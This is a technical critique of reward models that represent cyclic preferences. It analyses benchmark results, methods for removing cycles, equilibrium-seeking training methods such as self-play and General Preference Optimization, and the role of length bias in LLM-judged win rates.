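*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by having models pick the one right answer out of four on most prompts, where guessing scores 25%. Its 1,865 prompts cover six domains, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the domain scores, so a domain with 102 prompts counts as much as one with 495.

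On this benchmark, the General Preference Model with one plane scored 70.08% with Llama, compared with 70.10% for the scalar model. Huang and colleagues' hybrid model scored 70.95%. With Gemma, the hybrid beat the scalar model by 1.7 points.

Converting the domain scores back into numbers of prompts gives every prompt equal weight. With Llama, the General Preference Model with one plane answered 16 more prompts correctly than the scalar model, and the hybrid with one plane answered 32 more. With Gemma, the General Preference Model answered 27 fewer and the hybrid 33 more. The hybrid's advantage was therefore about 1.7 points with both Llama and Gemma, while the General Preference Model beat the scalar model only with Llama.

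The hybrid's gains with Llama come mainly from two domains. It got 19 more prompts right in Focus, which tests whether a model detects off-topic answers, and 18 more in Factuality, which tests whether it detects factual errors. It got eight fewer right in Math. In all three domains, the labels mark one answer as better because the others contain a fault, so cyclic preferences are unlikely to matter there.

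Huang and colleagues put more weight on the Ties domain, which contains questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. They say the hybrid's "consistent superiority" there confirms that it can handle equally good answers. With Llama, it scored 74.51% against 73.53%, or 76 of 102 prompts against 75.

Huang and colleagues' Ties score may not measure what they want to show, either. Malik and colleagues give credit on Ties partly for ranking every correct answer above every wrong one and partly for keeping the gap between correct and wrong answers larger than the gap among the correct ones. Every Ties score that Huang and colleagues report corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 102, which suggests that they counted only the first part. If so, a model could strongly prefer one correct answer, such as "red", to another, such as "green", without losing credit.

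### Variants that beat the full model

To test which parts of the hybrid model matter, Huang and colleagues removed one part at a time: the weights computed from the prompt, the limit on the reward, or the rescaling of vectors to length 1. They did this for both base models with one and two planes, for a total of 12 comparisons. The reduced model scored 0.2 to 1.1 points lower in nine comparisons and 0.1 to 0.6 points higher in the other three.

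The best Llama score on RewardBench 2 in the paper, 71.25%, is from a model with two planes and no rescaling. Rescaling is one of the conditions Huang and colleagues use to justify calling the vector term cyclic. These design changes typically raise or lower the score by about half a point, and the hybrid's gain over the scalar model with Llama is 0.85 points. Both papers report one score for each configuration, so there is no direct estimate of how much retraining the same model would change its score.

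### How a pairwise model takes a four-way test

RewardBench 2 assumes that a model gives each answer a score. A model that compares answers in pairs needs an extra rule, and researchers don't agree on one. *CE-RM* (2026) leaves pairwise models out of its results on the benchmark because they are incompatible with its design. *Open Rubric System* (2026) compares the right answer with each of the three wrong ones in both orders, and counts a success only if the right answer beats all three.

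That rule is harsher on pairwise models than on scalar ones. A model that assigns random scores ranks the right answer first one time in four. A judge that flips a coin for each pair picks the right answer in all three comparisons only one time in eight, or one time in 64 if it must also give the same verdict in both orders. A cycle among the three wrong answers doesn't affect the result, but a cycle that includes the right answer always counts as a failure, because the right answer must have lost at least one comparison.

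Malik and colleagues avoid the problem for LLM judges by asking them either to pick the best of the four answers or to rate each one separately. They report the results of whichever method works better. Neither method can reveal a cycle. Huang and colleagues do not say how they chose among four answers with a model that can produce cycles.

### Three explanations for a gain

A cycle-capable model might be more accurate than a scalar model because it has more outputs, because people's preferences are transitive but not additive, or because those preferences are cyclic.

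More outputs can help a reward model even if every preference fits a single score. The General Preference Model computes weights from the prompt and limits how large the log-odds can be, and either feature might make training more stable. This explanation fits the RewardBench results best. Each prompt has only two responses, so the extra outputs cannot be helping by representing a cycle among the test responses.

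Non-additive preferences affect predicted probabilities more than accuracy. A scalar model cannot exactly match the win rates these preferences produce, but it can still predict every winner, so benchmarks that count correctly predicted winners mostly don't show the difference. A scalar model could lose accuracy because fitting the win rates sometimes puts the responses in the wrong order, as in the example with five labelers.

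Real cycles would limit the accuracy of any scalar model, but only slightly at the measured rates. For three responses compared in pairs, a scalar model can match all three verdicts if they are transitive but only two if they form a cycle. The best scalar model loses 1.3 points of accuracy if 4% of triples are cyclic and 0.1 points if 0.3% are. LLM judges mostly have cycle rates between these two. Cycles could therefore explain a cycle-capable model's gain of about one point over a scalar model only on a test where close to 4% of the labeled triples were cyclic, and the labels in both versions of RewardBench contain no cycles.

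A scalar model might still learn worse from training data that contains cycles, because the labels contradict each other. But if most training prompts have a single pair of responses, as is common in preference datasets, the data will contain few cycles.

Flexibility can also reduce accuracy. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) gives an example in which the true preferences fit a single score. A scalar model can estimate a response's score from every comparison that involves it, while an unrestricted pairwise estimator learns each pair only from that pair's labels. For K responses and the same number of labels, the upper bound on the unrestricted estimator's worst error is larger than the scalar model's by a factor of order √K.

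If we estimate the log-odds for each pair of K responses directly, and every estimate is equally noisy, a response's score is an average over K log-odds. The estimated gap between two scores then has a standard error √(K/2) times smaller than that of a single pair, or 2.8 times smaller with 16 responses. The General Preference Model is much more restricted than separate estimates for each pair, because it computes its vectors from the text and has only a few planes. But it still has to learn from data that preferences are transitive, while a scalar model assumes it. This may be why the General Preference Model sometimes does worse.

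### Better data and larger models

Training data affects accuracy much more than the choice among these designs. Malik and colleagues report a RewardBench 2 score of 84.1% for a scalar model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, also built on Llama-3.1-8B. That is 13 points above the hybrid model and higher than every LLM judge in their ranking, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) attributes its results to a much larger and better-filtered set of preference data. Its scalar models also improve with size, from 61.3% on RewardBench 2 with 0.6 billion parameters to 78.2% with 8 billion.

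Comparing models that differ in both data and design is therefore uninformative. *PaTaRM* (2025) controls for data by training scalar Bradley-Terry models on the same dataset as its generative reward model. But that generative model scores responses one at a time, so the comparison tests the value of written reasoning, not the effect of allowing cycles.

Neither cycle-capable design has a published benchmark comparison on a large model. In both papers, the largest model benchmarked is Llama-3.1-8B, released in 2024. Zhang and colleagues give training settings for the slightly larger Gemma-2-9B but no RewardBench scores for it. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the General Preference Model as a source of rewards but does not test its accuracy against a scalar model.

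The hybrid's advantage over the scalar model shows no clear trend across the two model sizes tested. On RewardBench, the best hybrid beats the scalar model by 2.4 points with Gemma and 1.5 with Llama. But the scalar model makes fewer errors with Llama, so the hybrid removes a larger share of them (16%) than with Gemma (12%). On RewardBench 2, the hybrid removes 4% of the scalar model's errors with Gemma and 3% with Llama.

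Cycle-capable reward models may have less to gain from labels produced by stronger judges, because those labels may contain fewer cycles. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that, among 20 language models, the more capable ones made cyclic choices less often on a set of Quora questions, with a correlation of −0.67. Position bias explains some of this. When the six models with strong position bias are excluded, the correlation is −0.60, and the rank correlation of −0.43 is no longer statistically significant.

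### A control that would separate the explanations

Researchers could separate the three explanations by training two more models on the same data, with the same base model and loss:

- **A scalar model with the same outputs.** It produces the same vectors and prompt weights as the General Preference Model, but compares each response only with a reference vector computed from the prompt. The difference between two responses' results is an ordinary Bradley-Terry score gap, so the model cannot cycle. Any gain over a plain scalar model comes from the extra outputs.
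- **A transitive model that is not additive.** It gives each response a score and an uncertainty, and divides the gap between two scores by their combined uncertainty. The response with the higher score is always the favorite, but the log-odds need not add up. Any further gain comes from non-additive preferences.

Only an advantage over both of these models would point to cycles. We can also check for a cyclic contribution without further training by taking a trained General Preference Model, replacing its predictions on each prompt with a ranking by average log-odds, and measuring accuracy again. If accuracy does not fall, the cyclic component contributed nothing to it.

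The test data would also need at least three responses per prompt and a verdict on every pair, ideally from several people. If the researchers hide all the votes on one pair, as Chawla and colleagues did with language models' choices, a transitive model must predict that pair from the others. The cycle-capable model can do better only on triples where people's choices contradict the ranking. Even then, the choices could come from a mixture of people with different but consistent rankings. Chawla and colleagues' mixture of Bradley-Terry models would be a natural comparison because each of its components is transitive. If it predicted the hidden pairs as well as the cycle-capable model, the result would not be evidence that any individual's preferences are cyclic.

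## Training on preferences that contain cycles

Developers can either treat cycles in a judge's verdicts as errors and remove them, or keep them and train the language model towards a mixture of responses that no rival beats on average. Both approaches have produced some gains, but most are small or may have other causes, and LLM judges scored the benchmarks.

### One cycle, several answers

Suppose a prompt has three responses with these win rates:

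| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B | 10% | | 60% | 35% |
| C | 60% | 40% | | 50% |

A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Their average win rates rank them A, C, B, and a fitted Bradley-Terry model gives the same order, with scores of 0.42, 0 and −0.42. The model predicts that A beats C 60% of the time, but the true rate is 40%.

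Without a penalty for differing from the first-stage model, standard RLHF would then train the language model to write A every time, although C usually beats A. If the first-stage model writes the three responses equally often and the penalty has a weight of 1, the trained model writes A 48% of the time, C 31% and B 21%.

The second approach treats the comparison as a game in which two players each choose a response and the judge picks the winner. A Nash equilibrium of this game is a mixture of responses that no rival beats more than half the time. In a 3-cycle, each response's share of the mixture is proportional to the margin between the other two, where the margin is the winner's win rate minus 50%. Here A beats B 90% of the time, while B beats C and C beats A 60% of the time each. The margins are therefore 40, 10 and 10 points, and the mixture is two-thirds C, one-sixth A and one-sixth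 B. Against this mixture, A wins 1/6 × 50% + 1/6 × 90% + 2/3 × 40% = 50% of the time. B and C also win exactly 50%.

The equilibrium therefore gives the most weight to C, which has only the second-best average. A alone loses to C 60% of the time, and C alone loses to B 60% of the time, but the mixture breaks even against all three. Its worst case is therefore better than that of A or C alone, but its average is lower than that of A, which wins 65% of its comparisons with the other two. The worst case is a natural concern in a game against an opponent, but it is less clear that it matters to a user who reads a single response.

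### Removing cycles from the rewards

Liu and colleagues' method, Topological Consensus Rewards, removes cycles from each group of verdicts before the language model trains on them. It has four steps:

1. The judge compares every pair of responses to a prompt. Each verdict becomes an arrow from the winner to the loser, and a tie leaves no arrow.
2. The algorithm puts the responses in order. It repeatedly moves any response with no remaining losses to the front and any response with no remaining wins to the back. If there are none, it moves the response with the largest surplus of wins over losses to the front.
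3. It drops every verdict that contradicts this order.
4. Each response's reward is its number of wins minus its number of losses among the verdicts that remain.

The third step aims to keep as many verdicts as possible without a cycle. Finding the largest such set is computationally hard for large groups of responses, so the second step uses a fast approximation that takes under a millisecond for eight responses.

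Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with five responses whose true order is A, B, C, D, E. The judge gets every pair right except that it prefers E to B. A has no losses, so it goes first. Among the other four, every response has at least one win and one loss, and B and C tie for the largest surplus of wins over losses, with two wins and one loss each. If B goes next, the algorithm recovers the true order and drops only the wrong verdict. If C goes next, the algorithm drops the correct verdict that B beats C. It must then choose among B, D and E, which form a 3-cycle, and two of the three choices also keep the wrong verdict. The paper gives no rule for breaking such ties.

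Ties like this are common in small groups. With four responses and a winner in every comparison, any set of verdicts that contains a cycle leads to one. An isolated 3-cycle is the simplest case, because each response has one win and one loss. The result for the worked example depends entirely on which response the algorithm happens to take first:

| First choice | Order | Dropped verdict | Rewards for A, B, C |
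|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C | C over A | 1, 0, −1 |
| B | B, C, A | A over B | −1, 1, 0 |
| C | C, A, B | B over C | 0, −1, 1 |

Taking B first drops the judge's most reliable verdict, because the method counts a 90% preference and a 60% preference equally. The training algorithm then rescales the rewards within each group to a standard spread, so 1, 0 and −1 become the same as the 2, 0 and −2 of a group with a clear ranking. An arbitrary choice therefore affects training as strongly as a unanimous ranking does. If each response's reward were its win rate, all three would get the same reward and the prompt would have no effect. Since the responses arrive in random order, the arbitrary choices should add noise rather than bias.

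### Results of removing cycles

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO and Qwen3-8B with GSPO on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Both algorithms sample a group of responses and make those with above-average rewards more likely. Qwen3-32B was the judge during training. The table gives benchmark scores with standard deviations over five training runs. Arena-Hard uses difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena users. GPT-4.1 judged Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged WritingBench.

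| Reward | Arena-Hard, 14B | Arena-Hard, 8B | MT-Bench first turn, 14B | WritingBench, 14B | WritingBench, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 49.1 ± 0.5 | 49.2 ± 0.6 | 7.31 ± 0.04 | 7.95 ± 0.02 | 7.65 ± 0.01 |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10 | 48.4 ± 0.9 | 50.2 ± 1.1 | 7.93 ± 0.07 | 8.12 ± 0.08 | 7.86 ± 0.04 |
| Win rate | 51.6 ± 1.0 | 51.9 ± 0.8 | 7.58 ± 0.11 | 8.44 ± 0.04 | 8.39 ± 0.04 |
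| Elo rating | 52.0 ± 1.1 | 50.9 ± 1.5 | 7.87 ± 0.06 | 8.32 ± 0.04 | 8.19 ± 0.07 |
| Topological Consensus Rewards | 52.9 ± 1.1 | 52.5 ± 1.0 | 8.06 ± 0.10 | 8.56 ± 0.05 | 8.37 ± 0.04 |

On Arena-Hard, the lead over the nearest baseline is 0.9 points for the larger model and 0.6 for the smaller one. Both leads are within one standard deviation, and neither is significant in a t-test on these figures. The lead over win rates is clearer on MT-Bench, and on WritingBench for the larger model, but it disappears on WritingBench for the smaller one.

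Another baseline shows that an Arena-Hard gap of almost one point can be noise. Liu and colleagues also trained the larger model with rewards from HodgeRank, which keeps only the part of a pairwise table that scores can explain. When every pair has a verdict of win, loss or tie, a HodgeRank score is proportional to wins minus losses. After rescaling, that is the same reward as the win rate, unless the two methods count ties differently. But the model trained with HodgeRank scored 52.5, and the one trained with win rates scored 51.6. This 0.9-point gap between models trained on nearly identical rewards is as large as the lead of Topological Consensus Rewards over Elo and more than twice its lead over HodgeRank.

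For the same reason, removing cycles can change the rewards only on prompts with cycles. With four responses per prompt, this judge produced cycles on 6.7% of prompts, though cycles are more common in larger groups. The half-point gap on MT-Bench is therefore hard to attribute to cycles alone. The win-rate baseline's treatment of ties might explain part of it.

The advantage over win rates appeared with all four judge prompts, ranging from 0.8 to 1.7 points on Arena-Hard. It was 0.8 points with the prompt that produced cycles least often and 1.2 with the one that produced them most often, but these figures are too uncertain to establish a trend. The paper also gives two different scores, 52.9 and 51.8, for what appears to be the same configuration.

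Two simpler ways of breaking cycles helped less. Dropping a random verdict from each cycle scored 51.6, the same as win rates, and reversing a random verdict scored 51.0. Liu and colleagues take the second result as confirmation that cycles stem from uncertainty rather than confident errors, but it does not support this, because the differences are within the noise and reversing a random verdict would be harmful under either explanation.

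They also report that their method beats GRPO with a scalar reward from Skywork-Reward-V2, by 52.5 to 50.0 on Arena-Hard. Most of this gap cannot come from removing cycles, since training on win rates from the same LLM judge scored 51.9. The two runs appear to use different training algorithms, because the 52.5 matches the result with GSPO.

### Removing cycles from a judge's training data

Developers can also remove cycles earlier, from a judge's training data. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, had Qwen2.5-Max compare responses from 14 language models to each question in AlpacaEval, in both orders. If the verdict changed with the order, they recorded a tie. They then found every group of responses linked by cycles or ties and replaced the verdicts within it with a ranking by number of wins, with equal numbers counting as a tie. They kept only the original verdicts that agreed with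 this new ranking, about 80% of them.

In the worked example, if the judge's verdicts form the cycle in both orders, each response has one win and all three pairs become ties. None of the original verdicts match these ties, so the filter removes them all and the prompt contributes no training data. This is more cautious than training on an arbitrary ranking, but it also discards the 90% preference for A over B.

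Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the full and the filtered data. The table gives averages over five training sets.

| Measure | Full data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Responses involved in an intransitive group | 64.3% | 50.5% |
| Agreement with human annotators | 66.5% | 67.1% |
| Rank correlation with human rankings of models | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The first measure is much higher than the cycle rates of LLM judges because it includes violations caused by ties, and because one violation can draw many responses into the same group. Removing a random 20% of the data had little effect on this measure, so it matters which verdicts are removed. But when a verdict changes with the order of the responses, the two versions can't both agree with the new ranking, so the filter also removes at least one of them. The judge may therefore have become more transitive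 partly because it learned less position bias.

The 0.6-point gain in human agreement is about four questions on a test of about 650, which is too few to show that the filtered judge is better. Yu and colleagues did not train a model on the judge's verdicts, so their experiment doesn't show whether the filter leads to a better language model.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* applies a similar idea to tens of millions of preference pairs. Its developers attribute cycles to near ties, subjective tasks with several good answers, and annotators with conflicting tastes. They first train a "gold" reward model on pairs that people have checked. From the remaining data, they keep a pair if its label agrees with the gold model and with either a second reward model or a panel of LLM judges.

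Both reward models are scalar Bradley-Terry models, so this filter can never keep a whole cycle. A gold model that ranks the responses in the worked example A, B, C would reject the label that C beats A. One that ranks them A, C, B, in line with the average win rates, would reject both that label and the label that B beats C, leaving only the label that A beats B.

The developers also trained an experimental version on pairs that the filter had discarded, with the labels reversed. In the worked example, this would turn the cycle into the ranking A, C, B. The average score over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8% to 88.6%. The reversed labels therefore helped overall, but this does not show that reversing the labels in cycles helped. The paper does not report how many cycles there were, and it describes them as conflicts among similar prompts and responses, which is broader than a cycle among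 responses to one prompt.

Filtering can also remove minority preferences. If the preferences of three groups of annotators form a Condorcet cycle, any scalar filter must discard a majority preference. The developers acknowledge that their guidelines may not fully capture minority preferences, and that some discarded pairs may be neither wrong nor useless.

### Keeping cycles and looking for an equilibrium

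Liu, Long and colleagues proved that, if no pair of responses is split exactly in half, an equilibrium mixes responses if and only if there is no Condorcet winner, meaning a response that beats every other. If there is a Condorcet winner, any mixture that includes other responses loses to it on average, so the equilibrium must be that response alone. Conversely, if the equilibrium is a single response, no other response beats it, and since there are no ties, it is the Condorcet winner.

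A cycle among inferior responses doesn't change the equilibrium. If a fourth response D beats A, B and C, the model should always write D. The equilibrium reflects minority tastes only when there is no Condorcet winner. In a population with equal numbers of Annas, Bens and Chloes, the mixture gives each group its favorite a third of the time. But if the same 60% of people prefer one response to every alternative, the model always writes that response, whatever the other 40% prefer.

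Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains a language model towards such an equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues describe the model's goal as maximising its chance of winning against a competing model with the same goal. The method needs only the probability that one response beats another, so a pairwise preference model can supply the reward.

Self-play preference optimization, a 2024 method by Yue Wu and colleagues, trains a model in rounds. In each round, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and a preference model estimates each response's win rate against the others. Training then makes responses with high win rates more likely. The updated model writes the responses for the next round, so each response is always compared with others from the latest version of the model.

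Within each round, this reward is an ordinary scalar score, so a cycle can have an effect only across rounds. In the worked example, if the model starts by writing A, B and C equally often, A has the highest average and becomes more common. C then gains because it beats A, and B gains once C is common. A scalar reward model would keep favoring A.

The win-rate baseline in the experiments by Liu and colleagues works the same way. It rewards each response for beating other responses from the current model, so it is a simple form of self-play that keeps the cycles. The Arena-Hard comparison, 52.9 against 51.6, is therefore a rough test of removing cycles against keeping them, and the difference is not statistically significant.

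### Training on log-odds

General Preference Optimization, by Zhang and colleagues, follows the same procedure but replaces win rates with log-odds, which the General Preference Model produces directly. A response's reward is its average log-odds against the group. In the first round of the worked example, A gets 0.60, C gets 0 and B gets −0.60, the same as their HodgeRank scores.

Using log-odds instead of win rates changes the equilibrium because log-odds have no upper limit, which gives lopsided comparisons more weight. A's log-odds against B are 2.20, and the other two winning log-odds are 0.41 each. The equilibrium mixture is 73% C and 13.5% each of A and B, compared with 67% and 17% with win rates. If A beat B 99% of the time instead of 90%, C's share would rise to 71% with win rates and 85% with log-odds. Using log-odds therefore makes the result depend more on how well the preference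 model estimates extreme probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their method approaches an equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. The theorem applies to the average of the models from all rounds, but their experiments test the latest model after one, two and three rounds. To use the average, a developer would have to store every version and pick one at random for each response.

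The difference matters when there is a cycle. We can apply the method's idealised update to the worked example, with a step size of 1:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| 2 | 63% | 5% | 32% |
| 3 | 60% | 1% | 39% |
| Equilibrium | 13.5% | 13.5% | 73% |

After three rounds, the model still mostly writes A. C overtakes A in the fifth round, and B recovers only after C has become dominant. Three rounds of training may therefore give much the same result as training on a scalar reward, even when the preference model represents the cycle perfectly.

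Huang and colleagues' hybrid model has separate scalar and cyclic outputs. Its published training schedule relies mainly on the scalar reward at first and shifts towards the cyclic signal later, so that the model learns clear differences in quality before finer ones.

A possible drawback, shown by the worked example, is that a gradual change in the schedule can abruptly change what the language model is supposed to learn. The example's log-odds split into scores of 0.60, 0 and −0.60 for A, C and B, plus a cyclic component of 1.00 on each pair. As long as the weight on the cyclic component is less than about 60% of the weight on the scores, A beats both rivals and the equilibrium is A alone. Just above that point, the cycle appears and the equilibrium jumps to almost pure C. As the weight on the scores falls to zero, the mixture approaches one-third each.

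### Longer answers and higher win rates

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with rewards from either a General Preference Model or a scalar Bradley-Terry model. They tried two sizes of reward model (2 and 8 billion parameters) and two training methods, self-play preference optimization and their own, for three rounds each. GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained model's answers on AlpacaEval with a fixed set of reference answers, also from GPT-4-Turbo. The benchmark gives a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. The table shows the results after the third round, with the scalar model's figure first.

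| Reward model and method | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, self-play | 42.12% → 45.61% | 40.01% → 36.06% | 2,136 → 2,498 |
| 2B, General Preference Optimization | 44.20% → 48.25% | 42.21% → 37.74% | 2,151 → 2,582 |
| 8B, self-play | 40.92% → 41.64% | 42.55% → 39.45% | 1,948 → 2,385 |
| 8B, General Preference Optimization | 38.56% → 41.54% | 40.37% → 38.98% | 1,969 → 3,249 |

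Over all three rounds, the General Preference Model gave a higher raw win rate in all 12 comparisons and a lower length-controlled win rate in 10 of them. The resulting answers were longer every time. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the raw win rate was again higher in all 12, and the length-controlled rate was lower in eight. Zhang and colleagues highlight the raw win rates in the main text and discuss length in an appendix. They suggest that their model may reward answers that cover several aspects of a question, which tend to be longer.

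A simpler explanation is that the preference model learned a stronger preference for long answers, which the judge also favors, and a scalar reward could express that preference just as well. When Zhang and colleagues changed the training objective to account for length, the length-controlled win rates after one round were almost equal, at 45.55% for the General Preference Model and 45.51% for the scalar one. With the General Preference Model, the raw win rate was still about five points higher and the answers were still longer.

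The results on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 scored, were also mixed. With the smaller reward models, the General Preference Model did better in four of six comparisons. With the larger ones, it did worse in all six. In the third round of General Preference Optimization, the score fell to 7.54, below the 8.03 the model scored before any training. That run also had the longest answers.

An equilibrium is supposed to guarantee a minimum result against any rival, which these benchmarks don't test. AlpacaEval uses fixed reference answers, and a mixture of responses can't beat the best single response on such a test. A better test would compare the trained models directly with each other and with other strong models, and report each one's worst result.

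### Online reinforcement learning with several planes

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports much larger gains from the same kind of preference model. The method samples new responses at every training step instead of working in rounds. For each prompt, the language model writes eight responses, and a General Preference Model with three planes compares them. Within each plane, the method averages each response's log-odds against the other seven and rescales these averages to a standard spread. It then sums the rescaled averages across planes, using the preference model's weights for that prompt, and passes the total to GRPO as the reward.

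The rescaling is meant to stop the language model from exploiting a single aspect of quality, such as length. A second mechanism tracks how much of the variation in rewards comes from each plane. If the balance shifts too far from its starting point, the method reduces the weight of the dominant plane and increases the penalty for differing from the original model.

The paper compares this method with GRPO using a scalar Bradley-Terry reward, both starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and using reward models with 8 billion parameters.

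| Benchmark | Scalar reward | General Preference Model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 41.92% | 56.51% |
| AlpacaEval, raw | 40.51% | 48.33% |
| AlpacaEval, average length | 1,893 | 1,600 |
| MT-Bench | 7.69 | 8.33 |
| WildBench score | 35.41 | 37.98 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 0.8% | 1.3% |

This time the answers were shorter, so the gain can't come from a preference for longer answers. On AlpacaEval the gain is too large to dismiss as noise, although the paper gives no error bars. On Arena-Hard it is only about two or three of the 500 prompts. The researchers again used LLM judges, which they acknowledge are biased towards certain lengths and styles.

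The experiments suggest that most of the gain does not come from cycles. With a single plane, the length-controlled win rate was 44.21%, 2.3 points above the scalar reward. Going from one plane to three added the other 12.3 points. One plane can already represent a 3-cycle, although the paper treats the one-plane version as equivalent to a scalar reward. Comparing one plane with three therefore does not separate a model that can represent cycles from one that cannot.

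Other design choices also mattered. When the researchers rescaled all the planes together instead of separately, the win rate fell by about four points and the average answer length grew to 2,104. Without the monitoring mechanism, the win rate fell by 3.7 points after three passes through the training data and 8.7 after five. Neither separate rescaling nor monitoring requires cyclic preferences, so a useful control would apply both to several scalar rewards, one for each aspect of quality.

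Rescaling each plane separately also changes what the language model learns. The total is no longer the average log-odds against the group, so training no longer follows the game whose equilibrium the earlier methods seek. Even if one plane separates the responses widely and another barely separates them, rescaling gives both the same spread before the weights apply. This may prevent the model from exploiting one aspect of the reward, but it can also amplify noise in a plane that carries little information.
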